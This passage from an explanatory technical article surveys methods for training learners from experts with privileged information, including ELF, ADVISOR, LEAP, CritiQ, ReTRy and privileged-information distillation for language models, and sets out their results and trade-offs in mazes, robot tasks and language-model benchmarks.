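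It isn't entirely clear what the explorer copies above the threshold. In the text of Walsman's dissertation, it copies the follower's action probabilities, but in the pseudocode it trains on the expert's actions. The results should be much the same once the follower has trained well, because its probabilities then match the expert's average advice, but they could differ early in training.

### Tests in mazes and monster rooms

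Walsman and colleagues compared ELF with seven other methods in ten small environments. Eight are the grid mazes, built with the Minigrid toolkit, in which a ball's colour shows the correct door. The correct door earns a reward of 1, minus 0.01 for each step taken. The learner doesn't need to develop a memory, because the program stores the colour of the last ball the learner saw and supplies it as an input. Each method trained on about a million frames, in ten runs with different random seeds.

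The other two environments use VizDoom, based on the first-person video game *Doom*. A monster that kills with a single hit guards one of two exits, and the learner can find out which by looking through a window. The expert already knows which exit is safe and heads straight for it. Here the learner gets only small greyscale images and has to remember what it saw. Each method had about two million frames and three runs. In all ten environments, ELF split its frames equally between the follower and the explorer, so it had no more experience than the other methods.

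| Environment | Where the learner finds the missing fact | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Single Branch | On the way to the doors | Behaviour cloning works; reinforcement learning alone often works but takes longer to reach the door |
| Backtrack (2 mazes) | Beside each door | ELF, ADVISOR and the two mixtures with an imitation loss all do very well; ELF sometimes trails |
| Late Explore | Near the doors, but out of sight of the direct route | ELF and ADVISOR do best; the same two mixtures make progress |
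| Open | In the corner opposite the doors | ELF does best; ADVISOR makes progress |
| Early Explore (3 mazes) | In a separate corridor | ELF does best in all three; ADVISOR does well only in the first |
| Monster Room 1 | At a window, after leaving the starting room | Only ELF and ADVISOR succeed reliably |
| Monster Room 2 | At a window, but the learner starts outside the room with the two doors | Only ELF makes reliable progress |

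ADVISOR's failures fit Example IV. In Monster Room 2, the expert's first instruction is always to enter the room with the two doors. ADVISOR's learner goes in because this instruction is easy to copy, and then has to pick a door without knowing where the monster is. The Early Explore mazes became harder for ELF the further the ball was from the expert's route.

ELF's lower scores in some Backtrack runs are expected because those mazes require little exploration beyond what the expert's advice covers, and half of ELF's frames go to a policy that it later discards. The paper shows learning curves but no table of final scores, so its results are better evidence of how the methods rank than of the exact gaps between them. The VizDoom results are less certain because they come from only three runs each. Walsman and colleagues built all the maps to bring out the problem and call them toy problems.

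Both methods did less well in a later test on tasks of another kind. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, used simulated robots that had to move with noisy sensors and no readings of their joint speeds. The methods that relied on a separately trained expert, including ELF and ADVISOR, did well on only two of the tasks, and they got rapidly worse as the noise increased. ADVISOR in effect turned into plain reinforcement learning, because the learner could hardly copy the expert anywhere. Li and colleagues say that ELF's guidance is indirect, since it reaches the learner only through the reward. It may also matter that there is nowhere such a robot can go to get rid of the noise, so $v_F$ has no useful detour to point to. (Their comparison was with a method of their own, which trains the expert and the learner together.)

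### Searching without reinforcement learning

Using reward brings back the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, which Walsman and colleagues accept as unavoidable in tasks like Example III. But many search tasks aren't structured this way, and imitation may be the better choice for them.

In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) used imitation alone to train learners to search. In their method, ASTEROID, the learner also starts each episode and hands over at a random moment, but to the expert instead of a follower. The learner then trains to predict everything the expert does after the handover, given the history up to that point. If the learner has already looked in one place and found nothing, the expert will always go somewhere else, so the learner learns to try places it hasn't ruled out. Predicting a whole stretch of the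 expert's actions also teaches it to stick with a guess. DAgger labels each step separately, which tends to make a learner waver between possible goals, and it did worse than behaviour cloning in these tests.

In simulated tasks where a robot arm had to find and handle an object with limited sensing, ASTEROID needed about 100 times fewer steps of experience than methods that used reinforcement learning. When the arm had to find a peg with a wrist camera and insert it in a hole, ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model that controlled the arm by writing short programs. In a test where a real arm had its cameras switched off and had to locate a cube by trying to grasp it, ASTEROID raised the success rate by 40% over behaviour cloning, though in only ten trials. The comparison methods included ADVISOR but not ELF.

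These tasks resemble the slot machine, since the learner also finds out from every grasp whether the cube is there. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help when the learner can discover the hidden information only by taking a detour that the expert never takes, as in Examples III and IV and the Early Explore mazes. For such cases, they suggest training a second policy on top of the first to learn the detours.

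## Changing the expert or the questions put to it

ELF and ADVISOR leave the expert as it is and use reward to make up for what its advice lacks. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, thought this impractical for language-model agents, because such an agent writes a reason before each action and would have to search an unlimited range of reasons by trial and error. They changed the advice instead. Their expert is also a language model, so unlike a route planner, it can follow an instruction not to give the answer away.

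### LEAP

Their method is called LEAP, short for Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege. One of its test tasks is ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent gets a goal such as "heat mug and put it in cabinet" and types commands to move around a simulated house. The agent doesn't know where the mug is. Training goes as follows:

1. The learner trains on demonstrations, as in behaviour cloning.
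2. It plays the training games, writing a reason and an action at every step.
3. In the games it fails, the expert reads the learner's history, reason and action, together with the privileged state. In ALFWorld this lists the objects needed, their locations and the best actions. The expert then writes a better reason and action.
4. The corrections join the earlier data, the learner trains again, and the process returns to step 2.

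This is DAgger with a different kind of label. The expert is prompted to use the privileged state without revealing it, and to give advice that someone with only the history could have predicted. In one game, the learner looks for a phone by opening drawer after drawer. The expert knows the phone is in desk 1, but writes that phones are often found in desks, so searching the desks would be quicker.

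The recommended action still depends on where the phone is. But over 3,257 training games, such corrections show where ALFWorld tends to put phones, and the learner can use that pattern in a house it has never seen.

| Task | Learner | After cloning | After LEAP | GPT-4o without privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar games (% solved) | Llama 3, 8B | 65.7 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
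| WebShop, online shopping (score) | Llama 3, 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode, Bash commands (% solved) | Llama 3.1, 70B | 60.3 | 71.8 | 71.3 |

The expert in all three was GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. The last column shows how GPT-4o played without the hidden information, which it had when it wrote the corrections. A learner that is "better than its teacher" has therefore beaten GPT-4o working under the learner's own restrictions, not an impossibly good expert, which by definition it can't beat. Choudhury and Sodhi attribute this mainly to the learner searching more efficiently, since GPT-4o's expectations about where things are kept come from the internet and don't quite fit ALFWorld. GPT-4o took 20.2 actions per game on average and the learner took 11.3.

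A further test supports this explanation. When Llama 3 8B served as its own privileged expert, its success rate rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then to 91.8%, the same as with GPT-4o as the expert. So in ALFWorld the improvement came from the hidden information and didn't require a stronger model. The InterCode result is much weaker evidence, because the lead over GPT-4o is only half a point and an 8B learner reached 49.9%.

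### How much the expert should use what it knows

Choudhury and Sodhi adapt the guarantee of Swamy and colleagues to show what the expert has to balance. After $N$ rounds, at least one of the learner's policies satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}J(\pi_E) - H\,\big(\epsilon + \gamma_N\big),$$

where $J$ is again total reward over $T$ steps, $H$ the cost of the worst single mistake, and $\gamma_N$ a training error that shrinks with more rounds. The realizability gap $\epsilon$ is the average distance between the expert's action probabilities and those of the best policy that has only the history. An expert that uses more of the hidden information earns more, which raises the first term, but it also becomes harder to copy, which raises $\epsilon$.

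This suggests a compromise, which they call the constrained privileged expert. Let $\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)$ be the expert with the privileged state and $\pi_E(\cdot \mid h)$ the same expert with only the history. The constrained expert is the policy closest to the first that stays within a fixed distance $\delta$ of the second:

$$\pi_\delta = \arg\min_{\pi}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E(\cdot \mid h)\big) \le \delta.$$

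Its realizability gap is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$. With $\delta = 0$ it ignores the privileged state, and with a large $\delta$ it uses the state freely. Solving the problem gives a weighted geometric mean of the two experts,

$$\pi_\delta(a) \;\propto\; \pi_E(a \mid s)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\; \pi_E(a \mid h)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ corresponds to a smaller $\delta$. (The printed version leaves out the division by $1+\lambda$.)

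Choudhury and Sodhi couldn't compute this for GPT-4o because they had no access to its probabilities, so they replaced the constraint with an instruction not to reveal the hidden state. To test the trade-off, they wrote five prompts that allowed the expert progressively more use of the privileged state, and ran one round of ALFWorld training with each. The learner solved 73.1% of games with the most restricted expert, 91.0% with the middle one, and only 5.2% with the least restricted. The least restricted expert recommended the right actions but stated the hidden locations in its reasons. Its learner did far worse than the cloned policy it had started from, presumably because it had learned to write down locations it couldn't know. The experiment shows that there is a best amount to reveal, but doesn't show that the formula would find it.

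LEAP can teach a detour that the privileged expert doesn't need, if the language model would advise that detour without being given the answer. In Example III, the learner has to visit the dead end D to read $X$, which the expert already knows. Suppose $X=0$, and the language model, when given this value, advises B 99% of the time and D 1%. Without it, the model advises D 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. The constrained expert then advises D 30% of the time with $\lambda=1$ and 80% of the time with $\lambda=4$. If the privileged version gives D a probability of exactly zero, no finite $\lambda$ helps. ALFWorld doesn't test whether LEAP can teach such a detour, since every cupboard the agent opens is a step in the search itself.

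### Asking less often

A robot's expert often can't soften its advice in this way, because it provides only actions. In *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, a paper from Choudhury's group, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) leave such an expert unchanged and choose more carefully when to use it. In their main task, a mobile robot must find an object in one of three drawers. The expert knows which drawer, while the learner gets only a record of the drawers it has opened.

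Their first method, CritiQ, is meant to stop the wavering between goals that DAgger tends to cause. In the expert's recordings, a robot halfway to drawer 1 always carries on, because the object is there. DAgger also asks for advice at that point when the object is in drawer 3, and the expert then tells the robot to turn round, so labels that used to agree now conflict. (The paper's analysis goes further and says that the resulting error grows in every round. Its inequality adds about $1/t$ in round $t$, which has no upper limit, so it can't hold indefinitely for an error rate.)

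CritiQ therefore queries the expert only in situations that the expert doesn't reach, such as standing in front of an open, empty drawer. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's episodes from the learner's. It gives lower scores to situations that look less like the expert's, and CritiQ requests a label when a score falls below a threshold. The learner trains on these labels and is also rewarded for reaching situations that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. It still learns to commit to a guess, as in behaviour cloning, but is also shown what to do after a wrong one.

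The second method, ReTRy, trains the learner by reinforcement learning, and the expert supplies only starting points rather than actions to copy. First the learner practises from situations in the expert's episodes, some of them close to the goal. Then the expert takes over from situations the learner has reached, and the situations it passes through become new starting points. If the learner has opened the wrong drawer, for instance, the expert goes on to the right one, and the learner can practise from any point on that path, with the reward only a few steps away instead of at the end of a long search.

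In simulation, behaviour cloning did about as well as picking a drawer at random, and DAgger failed entirely. Reinforcement learning without the restarts scored 0% on two of the three tasks and 65% on the third, pushing a block to one of three places. ReTRy was nearly perfect on all three tasks, and CritiQ succeeded 78% of the time with the drawers and did better on the others. On a real robot, ReTRy found the object in all 12 trials and CritiQ in about two thirds of its 12. But CritiQ trained much faster. It learned to try a second drawer within 100 minutes, while ReTRy took about 400 minutes to do the same and 500 to search all three drawers, according to the project page for *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*.

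CritiQ assumes a near-optimal expert that can label any situation, and a discriminator that picks out the right ones. ReTRy can work with a worse expert but needs a reward and a simulator that can start from any chosen situation. It also has to restore what the learner would remember at that point, which is easy here because the memory is a list of opened drawers. Kim and colleagues say that mixing imitation and reward, as ELF and ADVISOR do, can make training unstable, but they didn't test either method.

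Neither method has been tested on a task like Example III, where looking and acting are separate. CritiQ would fail there because all its labels come from an expert that never advises going to D. ReTRy could succeed, since reward alone determines what it learns, but the expert's episodes don't pass through D, so the learner would first have to reach D by chance. After that, the expert's route from D to the correct exit would provide useful starting points.

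### Training the expert with its learner in mind

If the expert is itself a trained policy, its designers can make it easier to copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train the expert and the learner together and subtract a penalty from the expert's reward wherever the learner would act differently. The expert in effect maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_L(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big],$$

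where $\pi_L$ is the learner's policy. Computing the penalty directly would mean rendering a camera image at every step, which is slow. A third network therefore predicts the learner's actions from the expert's own inputs, and only a sample of situations needs images. The same penalty also adjusts the expert's network directly, so that its internal features come closer to ones the learner can work out from a picture.

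In a small maze, only the expert can tell safe tiles from lava. An ordinary expert goes straight through, and learners that imitate it die in the lava. With the penalty, the expert learns to walk round the maze, and the learner follows it to the goal in every test.

The more interesting result concerns a drone that has to avoid pillars. The expert is given the distance to each pillar, so it doesn't need to point the camera anywhere in particular, but the learner has only the camera. With the penalty, the expert learned to turn the camera in the direction of flight, because the learner can predict its manoeuvres only when the pillars are in view. The learner's success rate was 46%, compared with 38% for the same system without the penalty and 8% for DAgger. These are averages over three training runs, and the 38% has a standard deviation of 11 points, so the uncertainty is considerable. When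 a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking its own camera, the success rate was 88% with the penalty, 61% without it and 34% for DAgger. Other penalty weights gave between 77% and 95%.

Kim and colleagues object that changing the expert makes it worse at the task. The changed expert does take a longer route in the maze, but changed experts still succeeded in over 98% of drone flights and in every drawer test.

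In the drone example, this method can teach a learner to gather information that the original expert ignores. The same calculation applies to Example III. An expert that heads straight for the right branch incurs a penalty of $\lambda \ln 2$, or about $0.69\lambda$, because the learner can only guess between B and C. Going to D first takes two extra steps, which lowers the reward by 0.02, but it removes the penalty because the learner then knows $X$ too. The expert should prefer D once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.03, though it still has to try D during training and the learner has to learn to follow it there. The method needs an expert that can be retrained, so it doesn't apply to a human or a fixed planner.

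### Withholding the answer from the planner

One way to handicap a planner is to give it less information. *Racing the Clock*, from November 2026, tests this on a robot that has to find as many objects of one kind as it can, such as chairs, within a fixed number of actions. One planner is given the location of every chair and only has to work out a good route. The other has information only about the rooms it has entered and what it can see through their doorways. It has to search, using statistics from other buildings to estimate what the remaining rooms contain. A third, simpler program just heads for unexplored areas.

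Each expert supplied demonstrations in the same scenes and in equal numbers to Uni-NaVid, a navigation model that takes video and written instructions. The table gives the percentage of reachable objects found in ten new buildings:

| Expert | Expert, 150 actions | Its learner, 150 | Expert, 2,000 actions | Its learner, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all object locations | 91.3 | 28.3 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
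| Searches room by room | 45.7 | 31.6 | 98.0 | 72.7 |
| Heads for unexplored areas | 24.4 | 25.6 | 93.8 | 68.5 |

Before this training, Uni-NaVid found 28.3% of objects with 150 actions and 44.8% with 2,000. Imitating the planner that knew everything brought no improvement at the shorter limit, although that planner found twice as many objects as the next best. As in the simulated clinic, the expert with the best score was not the best one to imitate. The gap between the two planners' learners was widest at 400 actions, where the all-knowing planner's learner found 45.0% and the other planner's learner found 58.0%.

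The study doesn't show how much of this is due to the hidden information, because the two planners also differ in how they plan, one object by object and the other room by room. With 100 test episodes per limit, the 95% margins are about 7 points either way. The learners also have a weakness that a better expert may not fix. With 2,000 actions, even the best learner found far fewer objects than the simple exploring program. Over 90% of that learner's forward moves went over ground it had already covered, probably because it has to remember the building from video.

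A planner built this way can teach information-gathering because it has to gather information itself. But its designers must decide in advance what to withhold from it, and then solve the harder planning problem that all-knowing experts were meant to avoid.

### Language models as their own experts

In 2026, several groups turned the idea behind LEAP's self-improvement test into a general way to train language models. The same model is both the expert and the learner, but only the expert's prompt includes extra text, such as a worked solution or an error message. Training compares the expert's and learner's probabilities at each token, a short piece of text that the model writes.

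Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, use this to learn from a stronger model whose maker hides its reasoning and shows only its actions. They give the expert these actions as the extra text. In their main method, π-Distill, the expert attempts each task and is trained to maximize reward minus a KL penalty for diverging from the learner, much as in Student-Informed Teacher Training. The learner trains on the expert's attempts, weighted by reward. Because both have the same parameters, even training the expert alone can improve the learner.

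With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, π-Distill solved 44.1% of held-out travel-planning tasks. The usual approach, which imitates the stronger model's full reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning, solved 32.3%. On customer-service tasks for a shop, the rates were 31.1% and 29.1%. The π-Distill figures come from the best of three ways to divide the training between expert and learner, and the best way varied from task to task.

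They also tried three kinds of extra text. For π-Distill, performance generally fell as the text moved the expert's behaviour further from the learner's, which fits the trade-off in LEAP's bound. But too small a distance also caused problems. In some runs the expert and learner came to behave almost identically, and the expert learned to ignore its extra information.

The actions came from an agent that had no hidden information, so they already include steps such as looking up a customer's account, and the learner can learn them. The learner would have to discover through trial and error any detour that the stronger model never took. It can do this because the method uses reward, but the KL penalty doesn't encourage it.

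### When moving towards a better expert makes things worse

Many of these methods measure the difference between learner and expert with the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_L \,\|\, \pi_E)$. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that reducing it can lower the learner's reward even if the expert earns more. Their argument uses a single choice between an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The numbers here illustrate it:

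| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.400 |
| Expert | 74% | 1% | 25% | 0.745 |
| Learner after a reverse-KL step | 15.0% | 48.9% | 36.1% | 0.394 |
| Learner after averaging in the expert | 16.4% | 54.1% | 29.5% | 0.435 |

The reverse-KL step makes the new probabilities proportional to $\pi_L^{0.9}\,\pi_E^{0.1}$. The expert almost never gives the mediocre answer, so this step sharply cuts that answer's probability. Much of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, even though the expert gives that answer less often than the learner does. The last row instead uses $0.9\,\pi_L + 0.1\,\pi_E$, which always improves the reward if the expert is better than the learner. In this example the loss from the reverse-KL step is temporary, because repeated steps would eventually reach the expert's own policy. The loss may be permanent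 if the learner can't reach that policy or the expert keeps changing.

Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, which trains on the forward cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \pi_L$ over the expert's actions. A small idealised step then moves the learner towards the ordinary average. DistIL also attributes later disagreements partly to early tokens, which the simpler methods don't do. After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO, a reverse-KL method. In a coding test, the scores were 48.2% and 46.7%. These modest gains come from both changes together.

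The guarantee of improvement assumes that the learner can move towards the expert in every situation. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, whose solution follows from the question even if the learner can't find it yet, but not for the location of a phone, which doesn't follow from anything the learner has seen. In Example III, the forward cross-entropy is the same imitation loss that drew the fixed mixtures away from D, so DistIL can't teach the learner to gather information in ways its expert doesn't show.

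*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which the reward alone determines whether a token becomes more or less likely and the expert affects only the size of the change. A learner trained this way could keep a useful detour that the expert rates poorly, provided it finds one.

Some evidence supports this caution. In *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026), a small model wrote a solution, and the experimenters replaced one randomly chosen token with the token the same model preferred when it had privileged information. The model then finished the solution on its own. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 8.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 8.0%.
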